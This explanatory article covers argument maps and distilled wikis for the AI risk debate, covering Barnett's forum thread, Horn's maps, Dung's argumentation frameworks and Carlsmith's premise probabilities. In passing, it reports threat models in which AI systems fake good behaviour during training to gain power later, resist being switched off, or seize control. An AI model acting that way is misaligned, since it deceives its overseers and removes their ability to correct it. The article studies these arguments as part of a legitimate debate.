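# Argument maps and distilled wikis for AI alignment

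## What problem are argument maps and distilled wikis meant to solve?

Debate about the safety of advanced AI is spread across papers, blog posts, comment threads and interviews, and the same objections come up repeatedly and get the same answers. People concerned with AI safety have therefore taken up argument maps, argument wikis and distillation. An argument map is a diagram, or a linked set of pages, that shows the claims in a dispute, the premises that support them and the objections to them. An argument wiki is a website of editable pages that collects positions, objections and replies on a subject. Distillation means rewriting existing research or debate to make it easier to understand, without adding new results, and a distilled wiki is one whose editors have done this.

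For example, in December 2023 Matthew Barnett, who often argues against the usual case for AI risk, wanted to write a rebuttal but could not settle on a text to rebut. He asked about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom rank AI among the gravest dangers. *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023) lists twelve points on which he thought he disagreed with most of them. In it, he asked for the best article, or set of articles, arguing for more than a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. He had considered a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but Carlsmith had at first put the risk before 2070 at only 5%, so rebutting him might miss the people Barnett had in mind.

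The replies proposed about ten different texts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that he knew of no comprehensive, up-to-date article, and offered three partial ones. One argued that an AI takeover is likely if developers take no specific countermeasures, but Barnett expected them to take some. Another asked whether AI systems would fake good behaviour in training in order to gain power later, and Barnett thought it left open whether the faking would end in catastrophe. He had no serious disagreement with the third, on the speed of AI progress. Greenblatt then wrote out a two-step argument himself: powerful systems may well scheme in ways that current technology cannot remove, and they will succeed in taking over before the technology improves. He added that neither step was trivial and listed the open questions under the second. This was the closest the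 thread came to a case with separate premises for a critic to attack, and it appears several replies deep.

Barnett said he was unsure whether he would ever write the critique. In April 2024 he instead posted a list of his own views on AI risk in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, mostly without arguing for them.

### Four terms from the debate

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their makers or users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

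P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. These figures are hard to compare because people use them for different events. In Barnett's thread, Greenblatt gave about 25% to an AI takeover, meaning something like a coup or revolution by the machines, and thought extinction unlikely even then. One commenter preferred to estimate the chance of "catastrophe" because extinction was not his only worry. Someone else would consider rule by a friendly, well-aligned AI a catastrophe, and noted that others call the same future a utopia.

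Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. A program built to maximise a factory's output and one built to prove theorems would both do better with more computing power and worse if someone switched them off. If the claim holds, a system could resist its operators without anyone having given it a hostile goal.

### Research debt

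Barnett's trouble is an example of a more general problem. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) describes it in machine learning and mathematics. The term is modelled on technical debt, which programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave the mess for later. Explaining an idea and understanding it both take effort, and more effort on one reduces the effort needed for the other. Olah and Carter call this effort interpretive labour. When a field skips it, research debt accumulates in the form of poor exposition, half-digested ideas and bad notation.

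Their argument includes a simple model in which *N* researchers need to follow one another's work. Each spends an effort *a* explaining their own ideas once and an effort *b* understanding each colleague, for a total of *a* + *b*(*N* − 1). Suppose, as an invented example, that explaining takes 10 hours and understanding takes 2 hours per colleague. In a group of five, each member spends 18 hours. If everyone doubles the time spent explaining and this halves the time needed to understand each colleague, the total rises to 24 hours. In a group of fifty, the same change cuts each person's total from 108 hours to 69. A young, small field can therefore get by on rough explanations, but they waste many hours as it grows. Olah and Carter expect researchers to respond by specialising until the field fragments.

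Olah and Carter think so little of this work gets done mainly because researchers, in their experience, don't find it worth taking energy away from getting results. They think a desire to make research look difficult is only a minor factor. People who would like to distil for a living lack a career path, places to learn and role models, and the underlying problem is that colleagues do not count distillation as a real research contribution. The incentive is also weak in the calculation above, where an author who spends ten more hours saves forty-nine colleagues an hour each but gets none of those hours back. Olah and Carter don't see an easy way to hand the job over, either. One textbook writer cannot polish every idea in a field, and a non-expert cannot do it well, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much understanding as the discovery did.

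This is testimony from two people who distilled research themselves. They cite no survey, and they allow that other fields may differ. Their remedy included *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017*, a bibliography page, lists volumes of the journal from 2016 to 2021 and none later. That fits their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since journals stop for many reasons.

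The idea of research debt covers only part of the problem for alignment. A good explanation is enough for a theorem, but a disputed argument also needs a record of who objected to which step and what came of each objection.

### How maps and wikis differ from other formats

A survey article follows its author's outline. Saygin (2001), in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, described how this affects someone trying to follow an argument about AI: textbooks rarely cover every discipline involved and review papers keep to one area, so the reader has to work out who said what to whom from a heap of articles. A critic of a survey has to publish another article, which readers of the original may never hear about.

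An FAQ is organized around the reader's questions, which helps newcomers, but the host chooses the questions and writes the answers, and the exchange usually ends after one round. A forum thread is organized by when people posted. Anyone can object, but later readers have to read the whole thread to learn whether the objection held up.

An argument map organises claims by their logical relations, so a line between two boxes means that one claim is a reason for or against the other. A textbook chapter, *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, contrasts argument maps with mind maps, which link ideas by association, and with concept maps, which show how statements and events relate.

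A wiki can show the same relations in prose. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a short version of the layout. One entry has two premises: people who broadly agree about good outcomes today might, given far more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic, and AI may give some people that power. Its conclusion is that the result may be catastrophic by the lights of most other humans. The entry on losing control because events move too fast lists selected counterarguments, including that AI may also speed up the ways people take part in decisions. It then names people who have discussed the argument favourably and links to a full wiki page. A reader who doubts one step can check whether that objection is already listed.

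### Finding an argument and challenging it

Argument maps and distilled wikis are meant to make arguments findable and contestable, and a resource can achieve one of these aims without the other. If an argument is findable, a person with a question or an objection can reach it without already knowing who wrote it or where. If it is contestable, a critic can attack a particular step, have the attack recorded and see whether anyone answered it. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, their plan for an early wiki, alexei and Eric B (2016) wanted explanation and discussion in one place for largely these reasons.

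A 2019 Facebook debate about instrumental convergence was open to challenge but very hard to find. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and one of the best-known AI researchers, had posted an opinion piece telling people not to fear the Terminator. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador debated the idea with him at length in the comments. According to the text reprinted by Parlons Futur, a French site, LeCun objected that instrumental convergence would "only be relevant in a fantasy world", because people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would not be foolish enough to give them idiotic objectives and no safeguards. He denied that convergence would matter in practice, without disputing its logic.

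Many people must have had that objection, and some of the most qualified people were discussing it in the comments under a Facebook post, where a newcomer had no reason to look. One reader copied the conversation to a forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The copy was easier to reach, but its title leads with a technical term and the debaters' names, and a person who wonders why engineers would not simply add safeguards knows neither. The copy also didn't make the argument easier to follow. When LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the alignment debate, considered the post for its review of notable writing, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, written by one reader, objected that the exchange might disorient a newcomer. Rob Bensinger, who had nominated the post, evidently had a higher opinion of it.

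### Horn's maps

The main precedent is a set of maps of the debate on whether computers can think, which Alan Turing opened in 1950. Robert Horn, a visiting scholar at Stanford, led the small team that made them in the 1990s. *Using Argumentation Analysis to Examine History and Status of a Major Debate* (Horn, Yoshimi and Deering, 1997) describes students, scholars and laypeople who wonder where such a debate stands but give up almost at once, because no one can give them a map or an up-to-date briefing. By then the team had mapped almost 600 claims on six wall charts.

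The set they published in 1998 was larger. Yoshimi, who had worked on the project, reports in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that the team read over 400 articles and books and drew from them 801 arguments by more than 380 authors, in 77 regions of debate. The set filled seven paper sheets, each three feet by four according to DebateGraph's *Can computers think?*. Each sheet covered one question, and a forum post, *Visual maps of the historical arguments in the topic, “Can computers think?”*, lists all seven. One is whether a computer must be conscious to think. Another is whether Chinese Rooms can think, which refers to John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any Chinese.

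Horn (1998) explained the maps' layout in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*. Each region opens with a box that states the core dispute, followed by boxes in date order that each briefly summarize one argument. Arrows labeled "supported by", "disputed by", or "interpreted as" connect the boxes. A student who has heard of the Chinese Room can find Searle's box and follow the arrows to the replies and then the counter-replies. The mapmakers gave no verdict, which frustrated students and scholars, though Horn conceded that condensing and placing the arguments had involved interpretation.

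Horn's maps made arguments easy to find, but the maps were much harder to contest. A reader who thought a box misstated an argument had nowhere on the sheet to record the complaint, and a reader with a new argument had to publish it and hope for another edition. Horn admitted only arguments that had appeared in an established print or electronic medium, and excluded newsgroups, electronic forums and e-mail as too ephemeral. He also left out tentative arguments because, he reasoned, cartographers rarely draw a lake that "may exist". These rules were sensible for a printed map of an academic debate, but applied to a map of alignment they would exclude Barnett's thread, LeCun's Facebook exchange and many of the arguments that people in the field answer.

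DebateGraph, a debate-mapping website, later put the maps online and opened them to editing. The first commenter on its announcement, a follower of Wittgenstein, thought virtually every box was confused. The reply was that the confusion might be in the map or in the debate itself, and that open editing let people correct either.

### What would count as success

A map or wiki could help people understand an argument, help critics raise better objections, or change what people believe. Evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does the others.

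Showing that argument maps improve understanding would require testing whether their readers can restate the premises, and say which objection challenges which premise, better than people who spent the same time on an ordinary article. Horn's 1998 paper reports no such test. It offers one graduate student's estimate that the maps would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year of study.

A researcher could test whether argument maps lead to better objections by examining what critics write. Yoshimi claims that debate maps keep newcomers from repeating old moves. To check this, the researcher could count the repeats or have judges decide whether each objection attacks a step that the argument uses. Barnett also wanted better objections. The editor who featured his question on the forum remarked that answering specific arguments takes longer than writing up one's impressions and is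 likely to yield more precise ones.

Measuring whether reading changed people's views requires surveys before and after, with a comparison group. A shift in opinion would not show that readers had reasoned well, since one-sided advocacy shifts opinion too. People can also understand an argument without changing their minds. LeCun insisted that he understood instrumental convergence and thought it irrelevant, and according to the review of that debate, it is doubtful that anyone in it significantly changed their mind.

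Barnett's thread shows a small piece of progress that an opinion survey would probably miss. He and Greenblatt argued for four days about how bad an AI takeover would be. Greenblatt pointed to an older essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that he thought made his case better, but Barnett thought it supported his own side. Greenblatt then suggested that they had been talking past each other and asked for numbers. Greenblatt had already guessed that AIs which seized power would realise 10 to 30% of the value that the future would have under human control. Taking aligned AI built tomorrow as 100%, Barnett gave unaligned AI built tomorrow 15% and aligned AI built a century from now only 50%. Another commenter at once asked him why the drop over a century was so large. Neither man had conceded much, but the disagreement had moved from how bad a takeover would be to how much value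 delay would lose.

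## How is an argument turned into a map?

Barnett and Greenblatt needed four days of comments to find out where they disagreed. An argument map can shorten that search by laying out the steps of the argument beforehand, so a critic can point to the one that looks wrong. To make the map, an editor states the conclusion, lists the premises, adds any the author left out, and marks which premises support the conclusion only in combination. The editor then attaches each objection to the step it disputes.

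The argument from "competent non-aligned agents" is a convenient one to work through. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, regards it as one of the most common reasons for expecting superhuman AI to end in catastrophe. The short form in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has three premises:

1. Humans will build AI systems that are agents, which means that they pursue goals on their own.
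2. Humans won't work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare and human values.
3. The systems that people build or select will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.

The conclusion is that AI systems will control most of the future and direct it against long-run human welfare or human values. AI Impacts lists three objections. First, nobody has shown that AI systems would tend towards goals that harm people. Second, power comes in many forms, and a lead in competence may not overcome all the other forms in time. Third, the argument also seems to apply to corporations, so someone needs to explain why they are not an existential risk.

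### Finding the premises

The editor starts with the conclusion because a stronger conclusion needs stronger premises. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a version from June 2024 that concludes only that there is "some chance" of a future opposed to human welfare. Its premise about goals is only that they "may tend to be bad". The objection that bad goals are uncertain hardly weakens that version, because its premise already allows for that uncertainty. The objection is a bigger problem for the version above, in which the premises and the conclusion state what will happen.

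Most written arguments leave some premises out. The long form of this one, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), states two of them explicitly. The first is that humanity will eventually develop AI that is at least as capable as any human at nearly every task and much better at some. The second is that nobody will take further special action to reduce the risk, which makes the conclusion a forecast of what happens by default. AI Impacts chose this assumption because the argument is meant to help people decide whether to act. Barnett expected developers to take some countermeasures, so he could have seen from the second assumption that the argument didn't describe the future he had in mind.

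A less obvious gap lies between premise 2 and the conclusion. Premise 2 is that humans won't know how to give AI systems good goals, but the conclusion depends on the goals being bad, and a system might end up with tolerable goals anyway. The long form fills the gap with a separate step, the claim that the outcomes goal-directed systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts gives three reasons for this claim. First, nobody has a description of human goals to build in, and most goals that diverge from them would lead a system to seek power. Second, harmful goals are easy to find and can be profitable for a while, as with a system told only to raise a company's revenue. Third, machine learning tends to produce systems with goals other than the ones their developers trained for.

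Critics of the AI-risk case leave steps out too. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt three arguments common in the press. One is that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI does now. The first premise of their version lists effects of such talk, including more investment in AI and more influence over policy for technology executives. The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues wrote down this missing premise and then questioned it, since more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems.

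A reconstruction like this may no longer match what anybody said, so Swoboda and colleagues don't attribute their versions to the critics they quote. AI Impacts does name supporters and quote them. Nathan Young, who co-wrote the page, is on average 80% confident that they endorse the argument.

The editor also has to mark how the premises combine. The long form has three main steps, which AI Impacts numbers I to III: some superhuman systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be very bad, and such systems will get their way. The argument fails if any one of these is false, so on a map they share a single arrow to the conclusion. Step III is supported by two reasons, either of which would be enough. AI might destroy humanity quickly, or it might gradually accumulate power and resources until humans no longer control the future. Each reason gets its own arrow, because proving that no AI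 could destroy humanity quickly would leave the second reason intact.

### Three kinds of attack

An objection can attack a premise, the conclusion, or the inference from the premises to the conclusion. An attack on the conclusion, which logicians call a rebutting attack, gives a separate reason to think it false. An undercutting objection does not dispute the premises but denies that they support the conclusion.

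The last two are easy to confuse. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective on a 1995 paper of the same name, gives a medical example that helps to separate them. One doctor wants to prescribe drug D1 because the guidelines recommend it, and another prefers D2 because it did better in a recent trial. Their arguments rebut each other. An expert who says that the trial rested on too little evidence undercuts the case for D2 by giving a reason not to rely on the trial, without giving any reason to think that D2 is worse.

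In the AI argument, the first listed objection attacks the premise about goals and the second attacks the premise about power. The third attacks the inference, though less obviously. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) shows this by rewriting the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that humanity would want, and AI Impacts uses "maximise company revenue" as an example of a dangerous goal. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual. Yet most people don't expect them to end human control of the future. If the same reasoning leads from similar premises to a conclusion that people reject, then the reasoning is flawed or depends on an unstated premise.

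None of the three listed objections attacks the conclusion directly. Grace does directly attack an intermediate conclusion when she calls it unlikely at first sight that a superhuman AI could rapidly destroy the world, since no other entity has ever done so. A rebutting attack like this is less useful for repairing the argument, because a reader can find it persuasive without knowing which premise is wrong.

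The long form has seven counterarguments, but AI Impacts identifies which step is attacked for only two of them, so an editor would have to place the other five. The hardest to place uses horses as an example. A horse pursues goals mildly, and is useful partly because it doesn't pursue them at all costs. Perhaps the goal-directedness that makes AI systems valuable is also mild, and only a zealous kind makes their goals dangerous. In that case, step I is true in one sense of "goal-directed" and step II in another, so the conclusion doesn't follow. This is an undercutting objection as long as the term stays vague. If the editor defines "goal-directed" as the zealous kind, it becomes an attack on step I.

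### Answering the corporations objection

The corporations objection is the last of the seven on AI Impacts' long page. AI Impacts neither replies to it there nor links to a reply, though it labels the page as incomplete. Katja Grace last edited the page in September 2024.

The most detailed reply elsewhere is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page from the early wiki on alignment. It accepts that corporations outperform individuals on work that many people can divide among themselves. Boeing, for example, designs a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, and big-picture strategy seems more like Go than like airliner design. A corporation also thinks no faster than its members, who might refuse to take part in something monstrous.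 Its managers can go to prison for what it does, and it faces rival firms and governments of similar ability. A superhuman AI might have none of these limits. It could run much faster than people, improve its own algorithms and work with perfectly cooperative copies of itself.

Much of this describes a hypothetical machine, and Arbital presents the differences as potential ones, which is a weakness if the aim is to prove AI dangerous. But a defender needs only a relevant difference between the two cases to answer this objection, and several of the facts about corporations are hard to dispute.

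Other replies place the difference elsewhere. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, agrees in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that corporations are more or less agents, so he would not look for the difference in premise 1. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense, which bears on premise 3. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* saw no need for a difference, because corporations left unchecked could pose an existential risk too. When asked how people keep corporations in check and whether the same methods would work on AI, the commenter hoped they would but thought that general intelligence would make it much easier to find loopholes. That answer brings back a difference in ability, which concedes a good deal to Arbital's approach.

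A good reply changes the original argument. If corporations are safe because they consist of humans, or because they are not smart or coherent enough, then, as Grace puts it, "the original argument needs to make reference to these things". An editor who accepts Arbital's reply should add the premise that the AI systems will be much faster than humans, able to copy and improve themselves, and free of human members who might refuse. This is a stronger claim than "highly competent", so it gives critics of premise 3 more to attack. Another AI Impacts counterargument is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, and nobody knows how much room there is in the tasks that determine who holds power.

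### Working out which arguments stand

Once a map includes objections and replies, readers will want to know whether the main argument survives. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a way to calculate this. (Reasoning is nonmonotonic when new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.) Dung represents each argument as a point, ignoring its content, and each attack as an arrow from one point to another. He was trying to formalize an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

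He defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments together with a list of which attacks which. An argument *A* is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if *S* can defend it, meaning that for every argument that attacks *A*, some member of *S* attacks that attacker. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* can defend. The grounded extension is the smallest set *S* for which *F*(*S*) = *S*, meaning that *S* defends exactly its own members.

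On a finite map, the calculation starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks and rejecting every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and the process repeats until nothing changes. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe this as labelling each argument in, out or undecided. Arguments that are neither accepted nor rejected stay undecided.

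For the AI argument, let *M* be the main argument and *G*, *P* and *C* the objections about goals, power and corporations, all of which attack *M*. With no replies on the map, nothing attacks *G*, *P* or *C*, so all three are in and *M* is out. If we add Arbital's reply, *R*<sub>C</sub>, which attacks *C*, then *R*<sub>C</sub> is in because nothing attacks it, and *C* is out. But *G* and *P* are still in, and either is enough to keep *M* out.

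Suppose defenders also answer the other two objections. The reply about goals, *R*<sub>G</sub>, might be that training tends to produce unintended goals. The reply about power, *R*<sub>P</sub>, might be that a sufficiently intelligent system could quickly make up for a lack of money or allies. In the first round, the three replies are in, so *G*, *P* and *C* are out. In the second round, *M* is in because all its attackers are out. In Dung's notation, *F*(∅) = {*R*<sub>G</sub>, *R*<sub>P</sub>, *R*<sub>C</sub>}. Applying *F* again adds *M*, and a third application adds nothing.

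| Replies on the map | In | Out | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *G*, *P*, *C* | *M* | |
| To the corporations objection only | *R*<sub>C</sub>, *G*, *P* | *C*, *M* | |
| To all three objections | *R*<sub>G</sub>, *R*<sub>P</sub>, *R*<sub>C</sub>, *M* | *G*, *P*, *C* | |
| To all three, but *C* and *R*<sub>C</sub> attack each other | *R*<sub>G</sub>, *R*<sub>P</sub> | *G*, *P* | *C*, *R*<sub>C</sub>, *M* |

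The last row covers a critic who answers Arbital by standing by the comparison with corporations. The two arguments then attack each other, so neither can be accepted first, and both stay undecided, as does *M*. Dung's example of such a standoff is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. The grounded extension in that example is empty. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and can defend all their members. Nixon's case has two, one for each view. The last row also has two, one containing *M* and one containing *C*.

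"In" means only that an argument survives the attacks somebody has put on the map. The rule treats an unanswered objection as if it were unanswerable. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives at least one counterargument to each argument and no replies, so the rule would accept all twenty counterarguments and reject all ten arguments. AI Impacts did not conclude this. It called the argument from competent non-aligned agents "suggestive but not watertight" and thought the argument's conclusion had a non-negligible probability.

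### What different formats record

Dung's diagram leaves out the premises behind each point, so it can't show which step an objection attacks. An editor who wants to show that needs a format that records the premises too.

In 1958 the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme for laying out a single argument. It separates the claim from the data offered for it and adds a warrant, the general rule that allows the step from data to claim. It also has slots for the warrant's backing, a qualifier such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which here means the circumstances in which the claim would fail. For the AI argument, the data are that humans will build highly competent agents with goals incompatible with human goals. The warrant is roughly that highly competent agents get what they pursue, and the qualifier is "by default". The corporations objection casts doubt on the warrant. Toulmin's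 scheme is useful because it requires the editor to state the warrant, which AI Impacts never quite does. It has no slot for Arbital's answer or a critic's next reply, so a long exchange needs a chain of separate diagrams.

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel designed Issue-Based Information Systems (IBIS) around 1970 for planning problems that have no agreed definition and no obvious stopping point. Users record an issue, phrased as a question, along with the positions people take on it and the arguments for and against each position. Any of these can raise a new issue. IBIS suits AI Impacts' wording of the corporations objection, which ends by demanding an explanation. An editor would open the issue "Why are corporations not an existential risk?" and list Arbital's answer as one position. Another would be the LessWrong commenter's answer that corporations would be an existential risk if nobody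 checked them. But IBIS records each argument as a single block of text for or against a position, so the format doesn't separate objections to premise 2 from objections to premise 3.

The Argument Interchange Format, which researchers designed so that different argument-mapping programs could share maps, gives statements and inferences separate nodes. An inference node, called an RA-node, sits between the premises and the conclusion. Conflicts also have nodes, which can point to a statement or to an RA-node. An editor can therefore attach the corporations objection to the inference without disputing any of the three premises.

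*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, the commentary on a published map of the AI debate, covers an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon to Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk. They argue that the case relies on two meanings of intelligence: general intelligence in the claim that AI becomes superintelligent, and skill at achieving given goals in the claim that an intelligent system could have any goal. The map shows this objection as an attack on the RA-node. The mapping project also has a page, *The singularity claim*, on the underlying claim that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass humans. It includes passages from I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, so readers can compare the claim on the map with what its originators wrote.

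### When two arguments count as one

Müller and Cannon restated Bostrom's argument before attacking it. Bostrom assumed a singleton, a single AI that suppresses all its rivals, and used instrumental convergence as a premise. The restated version replaces the singleton with the singularity and omits instrumental convergence. The map's author judged the two versions essentially the same and gave their inference nodes the same identifier, which makes software merge them. Every objection to the restated argument then also counts against Bostrom's original. If the judgement is wrong, the map attributes to Bostrom a mistake in somebody else's paraphrase, and a reader who sees only the merged diagram cannot tell. But the author left open whether "the singularity" and "a singleton" mean the same thing. Another type of node in the format, the MA-node, could record them as equivalent without merging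 them.

AI Impacts had to make the same decision for a whole list. Its June 2024 list had eleven arguments, and the later one had ten. The first list had separate arguments about technologies that let small groups do enormous damage, about AI doing work for which a lone fanatic would once have needed many helpers, and about accidents with powerful technology. The second has one argument about "catastrophic tools" instead. It also adds expert opinion, which AI Impacts had deliberately kept out of the earlier list. The drop from eleven arguments to ten therefore doesn't show whether the case for AI risk became weaker.

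In a footnote to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI Impacts concedes that a "line of reasoning" is a vague construct and that people may reasonably disagree about which arguments are equivalent. It adds that the ten often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some describe the same path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. A reader who treated the ten as separate reasons to worry would therefore count some of the evidence more than once.

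Objections also overlap. The comparison with companies comes up again as an objection to a different argument, that humans will lose control by leaving most decisions to more competent machines. The objection is that people already avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than they are. If the editor records the two objections separately, an answer to one leaves the other unanswered. Merging them makes Arbital's page an answer to both, although it may fit one better than the other.

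An editor also has to choose how finely to divide an argument. Premise 3, for example, contains a small argument of its own, that the systems will be highly competent *and so* will gain power. If the editor keeps it whole, the objection about forms of power attacks the entire premise. Splitting it at "and so" shows that the objection leaves the first half intact and undercuts the step to the second, so a defender can see more precisely what to repair. But splitting also makes the map bigger, and few people would read a map that divided every sentence this way.

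An editor's choice to split a reply into separate points can even change whether the main argument stands. Suppose a critic refutes one item on Arbital's list, such as the claim that AI could work with perfectly cooperative copies of itself. If the list is mapped as a single reply, the whole reply is defeated, so the corporations objection stands and defeats the main argument. If each difference is mapped as a separate reply, the others still defeat the objection and the main argument stands. A careful editor would split this list, because the differences don't depend on one another.

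### The strength of an attack

Dung's framework records whether one argument attacks another but not how strongly. Baroni and colleagues write that arguments in the framework lose every feature except their identity. They consider this simplification a main reason for the framework's wide use but warn against treating the framework as a complete tool for formal argumentation.

The retrospective on Dung's paper illustrates, apparently unintentionally, how a map can leave out evidence. Its discussion of vaccination has four arguments. The first is that vaccination saves lives, and the second is that independent sources report serious side effects. In the third, major medical organisations call those sources unreliable for lack of scientific evidence. In the fourth, the sources call the organisations unreliable because of conflicts of interest. The first and second arguments attack each other,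 as do the third and fourth, and the third also attacks the second. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The same diagram also represents a debate about vegetarianism, and the calculation can't use any evidence the medical organisations have.

It also makes the verdict depend heavily on which side replied last. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* shows this with a premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, that once AI surpasses humans it will go on to create far more intelligent AI. At first the premise and the objections to it attack each other, and the evaluation allows either side. Adding Chalmers's answers to the objections makes the premise stand. One of those answers is the proportionality thesis, which says that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The premise falls if that thesis is attacked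 with the "complexity brake", the idea that progress gets harder the further it goes. If Chalmers answers that the thesis defeats the brake, the two attack each other and the evaluation again allows either side. According to *The Singularity*, another page of the project, Chalmers later analysed 26 responses to his article, which could supply many further reversals.

The objection to premise 2 on AI Impacts' list is only that bad goals are not certain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the list, who found the counterarguments "consistently bad", proposed the more specific objection that language models learn from human writing and already have a sophisticated understanding of what motivates people, well before anyone has built a machine with general intelligence. Each objection is one arrow on Dung's diagram, and either, however weak, would defeat the main argument if nobody replied.

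Later formalisms restore some of the missing information. Several let one argument support another as well as attack it. ASPIC+, which builds arguments from rules and premises, adds an order of preference to determine their strength, and other researchers have added weights or probabilities. An editor would still have to supply the ranking, for example by deciding whether the corporations objection is stronger than the argument it attacks, and people on the two sides of the debate would rank them differently.

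## How can a map show which disagreements matter most?

A correct objection on a list or map might overturn the conclusion or barely change it. To tell which, an editor has to measure how much the conclusion depends on each disputed claim. People working on AI risk have tried assigning probabilities to the premises of a single argument, mapping the hypotheses that underlie several premises, and scoring possible future events by how much they would change someone's mind.

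### Putting probabilities on premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case for AI risk into six premises and gave each a probability. This is the report that Barnett considered rebutting. Each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier premises are true. The argument covers the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people (65%).
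2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
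6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5.1%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit one of the premises, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. In May 2022 he added a note putting his estimate above 10%. The report still gives the original six figures, so a reader can't tell from it which premises he had changed his mind about.

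Because the total is a product, it changes in proportion to each figure. If Carlsmith doubled premise 3 to 80%, his estimate would double to about 10%. A critic of premise 6 might argue that very intelligent systems would converge on good values, so losing power to them would not be so bad. If this persuaded Carlsmith to lower premise 6 by ten points, to 85%, his total would fall only to 4.6%. Lowering premise 5 by ten points instead would reduce the total to 3.9%, because ten points is a quarter of premise 5's 40% but only about a tenth of premise 6's 95%.

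The effect of an objection also depends on how far it could plausibly move a figure, and a second set of estimates helps to show that. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with an unusually strong record of predicting events, to assign probabilities to the six premises. Carlsmith (2023) reported their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows how his own total would change if he replaced one figure at a time with either 100% or the superforecasters' median.

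| Premise | Carlsmith | His total if the premise were certain | Superforecasters | His total with their figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 6.4% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 12.8% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 12.8% | 5% | 0.6% |
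| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 40% | 2.2% |

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. If he adopted all three of their figures, his estimate would double. Arguing about how soon powerful AI will arrive would be a poor use of their time, because a superforecaster who won would move Carlsmith's estimate further from their own. The largest difference is over premise 5, where his figure is eight times theirs. A sceptic who wants to change Carlsmith's mind would do better to explain why people would regain control after a trillion dollars of damage.

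### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for many years, thinks people should avoid this kind of calculation altogether. The wiki page *Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

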